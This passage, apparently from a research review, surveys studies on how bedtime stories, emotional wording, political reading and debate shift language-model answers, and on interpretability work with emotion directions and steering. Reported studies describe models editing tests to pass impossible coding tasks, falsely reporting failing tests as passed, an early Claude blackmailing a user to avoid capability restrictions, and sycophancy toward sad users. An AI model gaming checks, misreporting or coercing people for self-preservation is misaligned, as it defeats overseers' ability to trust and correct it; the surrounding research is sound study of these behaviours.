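When all four agents had the same tale, they gave 16 to 41 percentage points more than agents with no added text. The standard deviations describe variation between single games. The margin of error on each average over 100 games is only about 0.01 to 0.02, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Großmann and colleagues resampled the games to calculate 95% intervals for the difference between every pair of texts, and only a few intervals included zero. However, they did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and with so many games even trivial differences can have intervals that exclude zero. In groups of 32, for example, the interval for the difference between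 Spoons and the old man's sons ran from 0.0007 to 0.0098.

These intervals reflect variation between repeated games with the same text, but not variation due to the choice of texts, which Großmann and colleagues describe as ad hoc. The comparison between cooperative and nonsense stories is in effect between eight texts and two.

The nonsense stories still provide the kind of control that the dark-story experiment lacked, because they are about as long as most of the tales. They raised the score from 0.55 to an average of 0.69, while the eight tales averaged 0.86. Texts with no lesson about cooperation therefore produced nearly half of the rise seen with the tales. The plumber story did as well as the *Odyssey*. Neither length nor a cheerful mood explains the remaining difference, since the highest-scoring tale was the shortest, and an automatic sentiment measure rated it the least positive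 of the ten stories.

In groups of 16 and 32 the ranking stayed much the same, and agents that had read the tale of the old man's sons gave 98% and 97%. A larger group splits the pot more ways, so the giver's own return on a token falls from 0.375 to 0.047 in a group of 32. That gives a self-interested agent much less reason to give, yet agents with no added text still gave 54%. They may have cared about the group, whose total gain per token doesn't depend on its size, or they may equally have had a habit of giving about half regardless of the return.

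### Free-riders and mixed groups

Großmann and colleagues then replaced one of the four agents with a dummy that never gave anything, and scored the other three. The average score fell from 0.86 to 0.61 for the eight tales and from 0.69 to 0.60 for the nonsense stories, which left the tales with almost no advantage. Four of the eight tales now scored below both nonsense stories, although the researchers describe the ranking as generally consistent with the earlier one.

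Much of the tales' original advantage may therefore have come from the agents' reactions to one another. When all four have the same tale, an agent that gives generously in the first round sees the other three do the same, and the generosity continues. The collaboration score combines this feedback with the tale's effect on each agent. First-round contributions would isolate the tale's effect, because agents choose them before they know what anyone else has done.

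In another experiment, with 400 games, each agent received one of the twelve texts at random. The agents told to maximise their reward now earned the most, 90.9 tokens over five rounds, and those given the tale of the old man's sons earned the least, 63.6. Großmann and colleagues conclude that mixing stories reverses the benefit of cooperative tales and that collaboration declines.

The earnings did reverse, but agents seem to have given about as much overall as they did in the twelve same-text experiments. Under the payoff formula, agents earn an average of 50 tokens over five rounds plus half the average amount given. The average payoff across the twelve texts is about 69.4. If each text came up about equally often, agents gave about 77% of their tokens, compared with an average of 78% in the same-text experiments.

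Agents given the tale of the old man's sons now earned the least. Everyone receives an equal share of the pot, so whoever gives least in a group earns most, and these agents kept giving. Assuming typical partners, their payoff implies that they gave roughly 95% of their tokens, about as much as before. The tale's effect on their choices apparently persisted in groups where those choices left them poorer than their partners, although most of these groups did not contain an agent told to maximise its reward.

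### Obedience to the prompt

Großmann and colleagues introduced every story with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story" and added that the agent's mother had read it every night. According to the conference version, this text was in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation and that models are trained to follow. An agent that gives more after this introduction may simply be following instructions by playing a character who grew up with the story.

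The nonsense stories had the same introduction, but they can't rule this out. An agent told to let a story influence it can infer from a story about sharing that it should share, but it can infer little from a nonsense story about a plumber. A better control would present the story about sharing as unrelated reading, without the claim about influence. Repeating the game as an exit probe would also help.

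A single line like this can produce much of a result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, and it also reruns an experiment on the spread of fake news. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits their existing beliefs. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. The audit classed about half of the prompts it could assess as constraining agents in ways that predetermined the outcome.

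It also found that when six models from 2026 read the instructions from published studies, they correctly inferred the purpose of those on public goods and shared resources about 91% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B is older and may be worse at this, but a story about teamwork followed by the rules of a well-known cooperation game makes the expected result easy to guess.

Stories can change what agents do even when no line of text mentions their influence. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) wrote three investigation games with the same structure and types of action, but set one in a disease outbreak, one in an IT department and one in a mansion after a diamond theft. They ran 1,890 sessions on three models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Agents talked to people most in the disease game, read documents most in the IT game and ran tests most in the mansion game. For these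 three actions, the setting explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the personality assigned to the agent in the prompt.

Agents did not choose these habits because they worked. In the disease game, more talking was associated with less success in two of the three models. Wang and colleagues attribute the habits to associations in the training text, such as the one between medicine and consultation. Their result makes it credible that a story can change a model's behavior even when the model isn't following instructions, but they measured how agents investigate, which is not closely related to values.

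### Teamwork words without a story

Even without the claim about influence, the tales might work through their vocabulary. Großmann and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative stories are full of words about teamwork. In the conference version, they mention a preliminary test in which they removed the narrative structure and kept the words. Agents still cooperated, though apparently less than with the full tales. This test matters most to the question of immersion, but they give no figures for it.

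Other experiments suggest that a few words can greatly change how much agents contribute. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents in a public goods game gave about 65% of their tokens after sentences alluding to unity and about 30% after sentences alluding to proportionality. That 35-point gap is about as large as the gap between the average story and no text, though it comes from only ten simulations per condition.

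*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares games with identical payoffs, described either as business or as sharing with friends. Across three models and four games, the friendly description raised cooperation by 31 points. The exact size of this estimate deserves little weight because it comes from cooperation rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not from new games.

Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why words matter. Personalities that stayed consistent across games usually had descriptions that named an available action, such as learning through conversation when the agent could choose to talk. When the team removed such words from one of these descriptions but kept its psychological meaning, consistency across the games fell by 95%. By analogy, a tale may raise contributions mainly when it describes something close to contributing. The turnip tale, in which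 every contribution matters, fits this idea well, but the soup tale doesn't, because it had the second-lowest score of the eight even though it is about pooling resources, which the game requires.

A direct test would compare each tale with a plain statement of its lesson, such as "Everyone does better when everyone shares". Großmann and colleagues point out that someone who wants cooperative agents could just instruct them to cooperate. They do not take their results as evidence of human-like priming, the psychologists' term for an earlier stimulus influencing later behaviour. They think statistical patterns in the training data are a more likely cause than intentional reasoning.

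### Other models and longer games

The team has since extended the experiment to networks where agents belong to several overlapping groups. In a 2025 poster, Großmann and colleagues report the same general pattern for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are 2024 releases from Meta, and the poster lists replication on other models as future work.

In another study, the effect of a story depends heavily on how cooperative a model already is. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a 15-round public goods game in which agents could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. With no story, Llama 3.3 70B gave 93.5% of its tokens, while o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 26.9%. The researchers then retold the rules as a community project in which neighbours invest. Llama gave 94.0%, but it had hardly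 any room to give more. o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 46% of its turns, down from 69%. The researchers conclude that the retelling made no significant difference, but they ran it only once, so it could still have had a real effect on o1-mini.

Studies of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar conflict, also have mixed results. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that most models chose the selfish option when they saw only a table of payoffs, and cooperated more when the same conflict was presented as a realistic scenario. Adding explicit payoffs to the scenarios made the models more self-interested again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, several models kept cooperating more than people did, even when the options had the neutral labels blue and yellow.

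Any influence from a story may also fade as the game goes on. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior*, when the game was called the "Teamwork Game", agents gave 75% of their tokens in the first round and 55% in the fifth. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds an agent could see. In one game, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 85% of the time when it could see five past rounds and 25% when it could see eighty, while Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time at every length. The five-round games in *The Power of Stories* are too short to show which of these patterns the effect of a bedtime story would follow.

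## Emotion in the scenario and emotion representations in the model

A bedtime story has characters, events and a lesson as well as an emotional tone, so adding a whole story to a prompt can't show the effect of the emotion alone. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added only a few words to a description of something a narrator had done, stating that the narrator felt a particular emotion and leaving the action unchanged.

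### A few added words

The main collection has 4,678 first-person situations from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Saim and Jiang kept the situations whose underlying norm is contested, based on an earlier estimate of how many people would accept it. For each one, GPT-5.1 chose a positive and a negative emotion from a list of twelve and rewrote the sentence with one of four templates, such as "Feeling [emotion], ..." or "Out of [emotion], ...". Saim and Jiang told it not to explain why the narrator felt that way.

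In one example, the narrator buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. One rewrite starts with "Feeling joy" and the other with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated the original and both rewrites from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, from the Justice part of ETHICS, the collection that supplied the scenarios for the moral test after the dark stories. These claims come in groups of four nearly identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for a dinner out. This is reasonable on an anniversary or a birthday, and unreasonable because his brother has died or because the narrator cheated on him. All four sentences in a group received the same two emotions. A group counts as reversed if the emotion changes whether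 the reasonable or the unreasonable sentences have the higher average rating.

| Rater | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive emotion | Groups reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
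| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
| Four people, 100 situations | +0.20 | +0.25 | – | – |

In the Reddit situations, Qwen-3-8B was the most sensitive model. Its average verdicts on the same act differed by 2.36 points on the seven-point scale, depending on whether the narrator felt something pleasant or unpleasant. The average verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly changed, but Gemini's shifts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so many of its individual ratings did change.

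Only four of the seven models fit both parts of the pattern Saim and Jiang describe, in which positive emotions raise acceptability ratings and negative emotions lower them. Most of the exceptions come from relief, which tended to lower ratings, and remorse, which tended to raise them. Without those two emotions, ratings from all seven models moved in the expected direction, though Gemini's rose by only 0.01 points with positive emotions.

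The rating prompt probably inflates the shifts. It presents all three versions together and directs the model's attention to "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". It also includes an instruction to rate each version independently, but the quoted wording could still signal that the researchers are looking for a change. Putting each version in a separate conversation would remove this hint. The experiment also lacks a version with a neutral opening phrase, such as "Feeling awake", which would show how much ratings shift when any phrase is added.

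### Remorse as moral evidence

Remorse is unpleasant, but in situations where people largely agree about the norm, it raised Qwen-3-30B's average rating of the acts by 1.79 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.76. This could be good judgment, since someone who regrets an act seems to recognise that it was wrong and may be less likely to repeat it, while someone who enjoys it may be callous. Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the emotion in a separate, unrelated anecdote, whereas here it belongs to the person whose conduct the model is judging.

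The reply is only partly convincing, because regret affects how much we blame a person more than it affects whether the act was acceptable. If buying the puppy was wrong, the buyer's remorse doesn't make it right. However, Saim and Jiang's template "Out of [emotion]" gives the narrator a motive as well as a mood, and motives often do affect whether an act is acceptable. Cutting off a daughter's internet out of compassion is arguably a different act from doing it out of anger.

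They also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations, and concluded that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models. But all four people, like the models, gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, which supports the view that remorse is evidence. The effect of anger varied from person to person, from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6, whereas models fairly consistently gave angry narrators lower ratings.

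Four raters are too few to establish how people in general respond. Their average shifts were about as large as GPT-5.1's, and Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, like the human raters, gave higher ratings with either kind of emotion. Only the most sensitive models, such as Qwen-3-8B, clearly differed from the human raters.

The groups of four claims are a better test because they have a correct ordering. If remorse makes a claim more acceptable, it should do so for all four sentences, and the reasonable ones should still rank higher. A model might sensibly give more credit for remorse to the narrator who cheated than to the one with an anniversary, but the cheater's claim to a dinner still shouldn't rank first. The reversals in up to 20% of groups are therefore hard to defend as moral insight.

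That figure still overstates the damage, because under the paper's formula a group also counts as reversed if the two averages become equal or if the emotion corrects an ordering the model originally had wrong. Saim and Jiang don't report how often the order changes when a model simply rates the same sentences again, so the 3% to 4% for the strongest models could be noise.

Anger is the clearest case of distortion, lowering ratings of reasonable claims by 1.50 points for Qwen-3-8B and 2.02 points for Qwen-3-30B. Across the models, negative emotions generally lowered ratings of reasonable claims more than ratings of unreasonable ones. Being angry doesn't make people less entitled to something, and those with justified claims often have good reason to be angry.

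Another way to answer the remorse objection is to tell the model that the user is in a mood unrelated to the act. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, did this with 200 posts from the same Reddit forum. They first had seven models judge each post as a stranger's story, then presented it as a message from the user. Even with no mood mentioned, the models withheld 27.7% to 46.3% of their earlier criticisms. Most withheld more when the prompt mentioned a mood, such as that the user had been feeling sad lately. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points.

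Recent sadness is not evidence about what the user did, so this result avoids the objection. But the user's message did not ask for a verdict, and Li and colleagues classified whatever verdict the reply implied. A model could tactfully leave out a criticism that it would make if asked directly. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence about what models tell sad users than about what the models judge to be right.

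### How researchers find an emotion direction

These experiments record only the model's answers. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a study of the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each layer of a model's network represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation direction is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as fear. Once researchers know the direction, they can measure how strongly it is present at any point in a text.

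Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated this part of the study on Google's Gemma 2 27B and explains the method in detail:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 205,200 short stories, each showing one of 171 emotions without naming it. In Hollowell's version, there are 12 stories for every combination of emotion and 100 everyday topics.
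2. The model under study reads the stories. The researchers record its activations at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and average them from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion e, they calculate v(e) = μ(e) − μ, where μ(e) is the average for stories about that emotion and μ is the average for all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as Claude's prose style.
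4. They find the main patterns in the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to account for half of the variation, and remove these from every direction.

The resulting directions are arranged similarly to emotion words in psychologists' studies of people's ratings. The main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. Hollowell used a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to have an Assistant persona, so a model can learn this structure just from predicting human writing.

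van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the same axis in two smaller models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The next axis, which runs from calm to excited, was less reliable. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories but never exceeded 0.21 when a model called Apertus wrote them. An emotion direction therefore partly reflects the stories that the researchers used to find it.

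Anthropic's team also tested whether the directions respond to the meaning of a situation. According to Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, the team gave Claude versions of a text in which a person takes different doses of the painkiller Tylenol. The fear direction became more active as the dose rose to unsafe levels. A direction that only detected frightened-sounding words would probably not respond this way, because recognising the danger requires knowing which doses are safe.

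Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, ran a similar test with a control. They used stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, to find a direction for a task going badly. They then showed three open models a message saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and the test had taken M seconds. The direction became more active as N rose, levelling off at around ten failures. Raising M had no comparable effect, so the models were responding to the failures and not just to larger numbers.

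### Steering, cheating and blackmail

A direction can be active while a model misbehaves without causing the misbehaviour. To test for a causal role, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs. In the open-model experiments, the change was

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the dose. A dose of −0.25 subtracts an amount equal to a quarter of the activation's length.

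In a study, Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust describes how Claude sometimes changed the tests instead of admitting that the task was impossible. The "desperate" direction tended to be more active in these cases. When the researchers increased it, Claude also cheated in situations where it normally would not.

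The same direction became active in a fictional company scenario in which someone threatened to restrict the model's capabilities. The model blackmailed the user by threatening to reveal an extramarital affair unless its capabilities were left unrestricted. This was an early, unreleased version of Claude, so the result doesn't show how often the released Sonnet 4.5 would do the same. In their account of the study, van der Ben and colleagues note that steering made both cheating and blackmail more frequent.

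The Transmitter also reports that activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led Claude to agree with inaccurate statements. A developer who suppressed desperation by adding calm might therefore reduce cheating but make the model more likely to flatter users.

The blackmail scenario is a short thriller, with a threat, a secret and a character who could use the secret. A model that continues it in the expected way may be completing the plot. Yu and colleagues proposed this kind of context adherence as an explanation for the effect of dark stories. Steering towards desperation doesn't rule it out, because steering could just make the character more desperate. To find out whether the model's judgment changed, researchers would need to ask it in an exit probe whether blackmail was justified.

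*Breaking Bad* examines the effect on cheating in more detail. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with two contradictory tests and told it not to modify the tests. The honest response was to report that no solution could pass both. Without steering, the model cheated in 97% of runs. The researchers then subtracted one direction at a time, each at a dose of −0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
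|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | About the same as with none |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Subtracting the desperation direction reduced cheating by 33 percentage points, but subtracting the nostalgia direction, which has no obvious connection to failing tests, reduced it by 14. Part of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing almost any emotion direction, though the remaining 19-point difference is substantial. On another task, adding the desperation direction raised the cheating rate from 41% to 83%, and adding the direction for a task going badly raised it to 87%.

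The model recognised at all these doses that the tests contradicted each other, but the dose changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. After subtraction, in the runs where it did not cheat, the model continued until it had used up its permitted attempts. After addition, it gave up sooner and edited the test. There was no sign that its beliefs about the task had changed along with its conduct. The experiment did not test whether the model had come to see cheating as more acceptable.

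At a stronger steering dose of −0.5, the model stopped cheating on the impossible task, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed, even right after receiving a message that the test had failed. An evaluator who counted only edited tests would have judged this the safest setting.

The effect also depends on the model and the task. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the direction for a task going badly lowered cheating on impossible tasks from 42% to 20%. But neither this direction nor the one for desperation affected Gemma in a business task where it could copy a competitor's work. The instructions didn't make clear whether opening the competitor's file was forbidden. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction matters when a model knowingly breaks a rule. This explanation fits the results but is based on one ambiguous task.

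Steering also shifts the models' activations much more than anything that happened in ordinary runs. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, the activation's component along the direction for a task going badly rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, roughly a tenth of the steering dose. At some point, 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level typical of cheating. Natural changes along this direction probably account for only part of the cheating, and a single high reading predicts it poorly.

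### Whether the emotion lasts

A grim novel could put a model in a lasting state only if the model's emotion directions stayed active after the grim passage ended. The Claude study looked for something close to this with a separate detector for a character's long-term emotional state. Hollowell reports that the detector failed. The passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and its readings on ordinary documents were very low. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it had fitted accidental features of its training examples.

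A model may carry lasting emotional information even if one detector fails to find it. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that such information might lie in combinations of directions, or in the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results from earlier text for later use. A method that reads one direction at a time would miss both.

The Qwen experiments suggest that the readings follow the situation rather than lingering regardless of events. They rose gradually as failures accumulated, so they reflected more than the latest sentence. After the model cheated and the task appeared solved, the reading fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on a solvable task. In runs where the model kept failing without cheating, the reading was still 5.6% at the end.

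Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found that small classifiers could detect the emotional tone of an opening passage from the model's later activity, for hundreds of tokens afterwards. That is a page or two, far less than a thirty-chapter novel. The opening passage is also still in the context, so we would expect later activity to carry traces of it, and these traces don't necessarily influence the model's answers.

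Luo Lab reports that when several characters in a text expressed different emotions, Claude represented each character's emotion separately. But a single emotion direction does not show which character has the emotion. A high reading for desperation in the middle of Mara's revenge novel might therefore reflect Mara's desperation and have nothing to do with the Assistant persona.

A novel could still change a later answer even if no emotion direction is active when the model answers, since its chapters remain in the context. An experiment could test whether the effect depends on the emotion directions by measuring them at the exit probe and steering them back to the levels they have in a fresh conversation. If approval of retaliation then fell from 17 in 100 to 2, the story would have changed the answers through the emotion directions. If approval stayed at 17, the story would have worked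 in some other way, perhaps through Mara's arguments or the pattern of her choices.

### Doubts about calling them emotions

Anthropic's researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. Rust compares this use of "emotions" to the use of "memory" for a laptop, which stores information without remembering as a person does. She thinks a different word would probably prevent confusion, but that good alternatives are hard to find. The more technical doubts are about whether the directions represent emotions even in this functional sense.

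The emotion representations may mainly track vocabulary. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, points out that when a "desperate" direction increases cheating, the cause could be a representation of desperation or of the words that usually surround "desperate". The story instructions in the Claude study prohibited both the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Hollowell checked 300 stories from the replication and found none that used its own emotion word, but did not check for synonyms. Hollowell also found that much of the arrangement of emotions was already present in the numbers Gemma assigns to individual words before it takes account of context. At that stage, the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.48, compared with 0.72 deeper in the network.

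Keeman wrote pairs of short scenes to separate the two explanations. In one scene, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. The neutral version has the same people and papers, but the fund has grown normally. Neither contains a word for anger. In earlier work with 96 such scenes, simple classifiers applied to the activity of six models separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. Identifying which of eight emotions was present was slightly harder without emotion words than with them. Models can evidently represent emotional situations described without emotion words, but this doesn't establish that the direction Anthropic used for desperation does so.

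Hollowell's replication counts against the simplest version of the vocabulary explanation. Of the passages that most strongly activated an emotion direction, 148 contained the word for that emotion, but the activation peaked on that word in only nine of these. The readings identified emotional passages fairly well but were poor at picking out individual words. They also didn't distinguish well between related emotions. The directions for sixteen kinds of fear responded to many of the same passages, and Hollowell says they behaved like a single detector of a racing heart.

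The directions may also represent something broader than emotion. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models and asked them to classify tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random directions and changed the activations by the same amount. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points and were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established a mechanism specific to emotion, since the directions may overlap with general positive or negative sentiment.

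Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reach a similar view about cheating. They split their direction for a task going badly into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder lowered it to 70%. The emotional part was a mixture of desperation, shame, frustration and being overwhelmed, and had a larger effect than desperation alone. They think the whole direction is best understood as the model's general interpretation of how the work is going.

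Models that represent emotions similarly can also behave differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared twelve small models and found closely matching arrangements of 21 emotions in five model families. The arrangements in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.81, yet the two had opposite tendencies on measures of compliance. We can therefore infer little about how a model will act in a frightening story from the fact that it represents fear and desperation in the usual way.

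Asking a steered model how it feels would not settle the matter either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) concludes that language models do not report pain states that researchers inject into their activity. The study also injected directions for emotions and for ordinary topics such as the ocean and bread. When the injection was strong, a Llama model identified the injected topic in 88% to 97% of trials. This accuracy does not show that the model was aware of its internal state, because it did equally well from the text of its steered answers alone, which were already about the ocean or bread.

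## Long reading and debate without a story

Stories, anecdotes and emotional phrases can all change a model's answers, but a political essay or a well-argued objection might change them just as much. If so, narrative would have no special effect. The main comparison comes from Geng and colleagues, whose experiments used argument and exposition, with almost no storytelling.

In each experiment, the researchers asked a model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, and then asked again with all of that text still in the context.

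### Four activities and two measures

In the debates, two models discussed a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds, starting from opposing views. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform in a public square but can't get a permit for amplified sound in time. One safety question is a request for a guide to giving gifts to public officials under an imaginary law that allows it. This looks like a disguised attempt to get advice on bribery. The persuasion experiments were similar, except that one model had to change the other's mind using a particular technique.

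In the reading experiments, a model read one of 14 political texts and summarised the parts that captured its spirit. Seven of the texts were conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven were progressive, such as Karl Marx's *Capital*. In the research experiments, the model searched the web for material about the same texts and summarised what it found. After each task, the model answered questions on up to 51 political topics, such as gun control and rent control.

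Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by making the model choose, without hedging, which of two opposing statements it agreed with more. They measured behaviour by giving the model a decision to make. For the dilemma about the artists, it played a city official, and a second model classified its decision. For the political topics, it used software tools. At a simulated border checkpoint, for example, it could inspect applications and had to approve or deny each one.

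The link between these decisions and beliefs is sometimes weak. In the published border example, the model denies entry to a traveller without the required documents, and the second model classifies this as support for stricter immigration controls. But a border official who favours open immigration could make the same decision, because the job is to apply the rules.

### Facts against empathy

The table shows how often two of the models changed their stated beliefs after arguing with another model.

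| What the other model did | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debated freely | 54.7% | 24.9% |
| Gave facts, data or research | 72.7% | 27.2% |
| Appealed to empathy | 65.7% | 29.3% |

The empathy technique is the part of the study closest to a story. Geng and colleagues told the persuading model to use concrete stories and draw comparisons with the lives of people in vulnerable groups. They took the idea from deep canvassing, a method in which campaigners exchange personal experiences with voters.

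Emotional appeals seem to be about as effective as factual ones, at least when a model makes them in the middle of an argument. Empathy did 7 points worse than information for GPT-5 and 2 points better for Claude, and the 2-point difference is probably too small to mean anything. If stories had a special power, we would expect empathy to do clearly better. But the stories were short illustrations of a point about the question being argued, and a long novel might work differently. Geng and colleagues list creative writing among the activities they did not test.

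The success of the information technique is also only partly reassuring, because the dilemmas are invented and there are no real facts about the city or its artists to look up. A persuading model could cite general research, but it could also make up a statistic, which would leave the model it persuades no better informed than a sad story would.

Other evidence suggests that emotion without argument persuades models less often than logic does. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. Purely emotional replies persuaded the models 24.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.7% for the people who wrote the posts. Purely logical replies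 persuaded the models about 50% of the time. However, only 1% of the replies (about 60) were purely emotional, and the models were predicting whether someone they were playing would change their view, which may differ from changing their own answers.

Emotional appeals can also sway models. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated policy questions with a language model, and their emotional appeals changed its response 40% of the time. One participant said that selling location data felt dystopian, and the model moved towards opposing it.

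Part of the large gap between GPT-5 and Claude has little to do with how firmly each model holds its beliefs. Claude often refused the safety questions outright, and Geng and colleagues report that this tended to persuade the other model that the request was harmful. If GPT-5 first wrote the guide to gifts for officials and later declined to, its answer improved. The 54.7% figure combines moral dilemmas with safety questions, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from improvements like this.

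### Stated beliefs and behaviour

The models' stated beliefs changed early in the discussions, while their behaviour changed later, over more rounds. The choice of persuasion technique clearly affected stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on behaviour. After free debate, behaviour changed in about 40% of cases for both models. The highest rates under persuasion were only slightly above that, at 43.9% for Claude and 41.1% for GPT-5, and came from elite cues, which are claims that respected people hold the view.

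Claude's decisions changed more often than its stated beliefs did, which may mean that a model can change how it acts without changing what it says it believes. This would be worrying in an assistant that can send email or spend money, because asking about its views would not reveal the change.

The behaviour measure may also be noisy. The model writes a free-form decision, often with many conditions, and another model has to sort it into one of two categories. A decision to let the artists perform at reduced volume could go in either. The classification might therefore change in a large share of cases whatever happens between the two questions, which would explain why both models and every technique gave similar figures. The slow build-up over the rounds suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation, since random changes should be about as common after two rounds as after ten. Repeating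 the behaviour question with no debate in between would show how much of the 40% is noise.

### What fourteen political texts did

When the model was reading or doing research, nobody was trying to persuade it. The table shows the average share of answers or choices that changed, calculated from Geng and colleagues' results for each text.

| Model | Stated beliefs, conservative texts | Stated beliefs, progressive texts | Tool choices, conservative texts | Tool choices, progressive texts | Stated beliefs, web research |
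|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 6% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 9% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 11% | 30% | 26% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 20% | 48% | 17% | 11% |

Grok 4 changed the most, with an average of 27.2% of its stated beliefs shifting across all 14 texts. Conservative texts had larger effects than progressive ones on every model. Geng and colleagues think this is because the models leaned progressive to begin with, which left them more room to move the other way.

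The texts with the largest effects differed between models. GPT-5 changed most after *Mandate for Leadership*, a long list of policy proposals for a conservative US government that directly addresses many of the survey topics. Claude changed most after Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, a work of philosophy that addresses those topics much less directly. Claude changed 43% of its answers after Scruton and 26% after the policy proposals, so a text apparently doesn't have to state a position on a topic to change an answer about it.

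AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, Jiayi Geng, concludes that more capable models often shift more because they absorb the context more deeply. The reading results give this little support, since GPT-5 shifted least of the four models. By contrast, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models try to persuade one another and found that weaker models were easier to persuade, and that letting a model reason before it answered generally made it more resistant.

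### More reading and fewer relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues also compared reading lengths of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Once a model's answers had shifted, they generally did not change further, even when the context became much longer.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found a similar plateau with a different kind of context. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. Each question followed a series of earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. This history moved the models' answers towards the majority answer by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier exchanges had the same effect as fifty. The effect was also the same whether the one-sided exchanges came at the beginning or the end. If stories work in the same way, the first chapter or two of a revenge novel might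 have most of the effect of thirty chapters.

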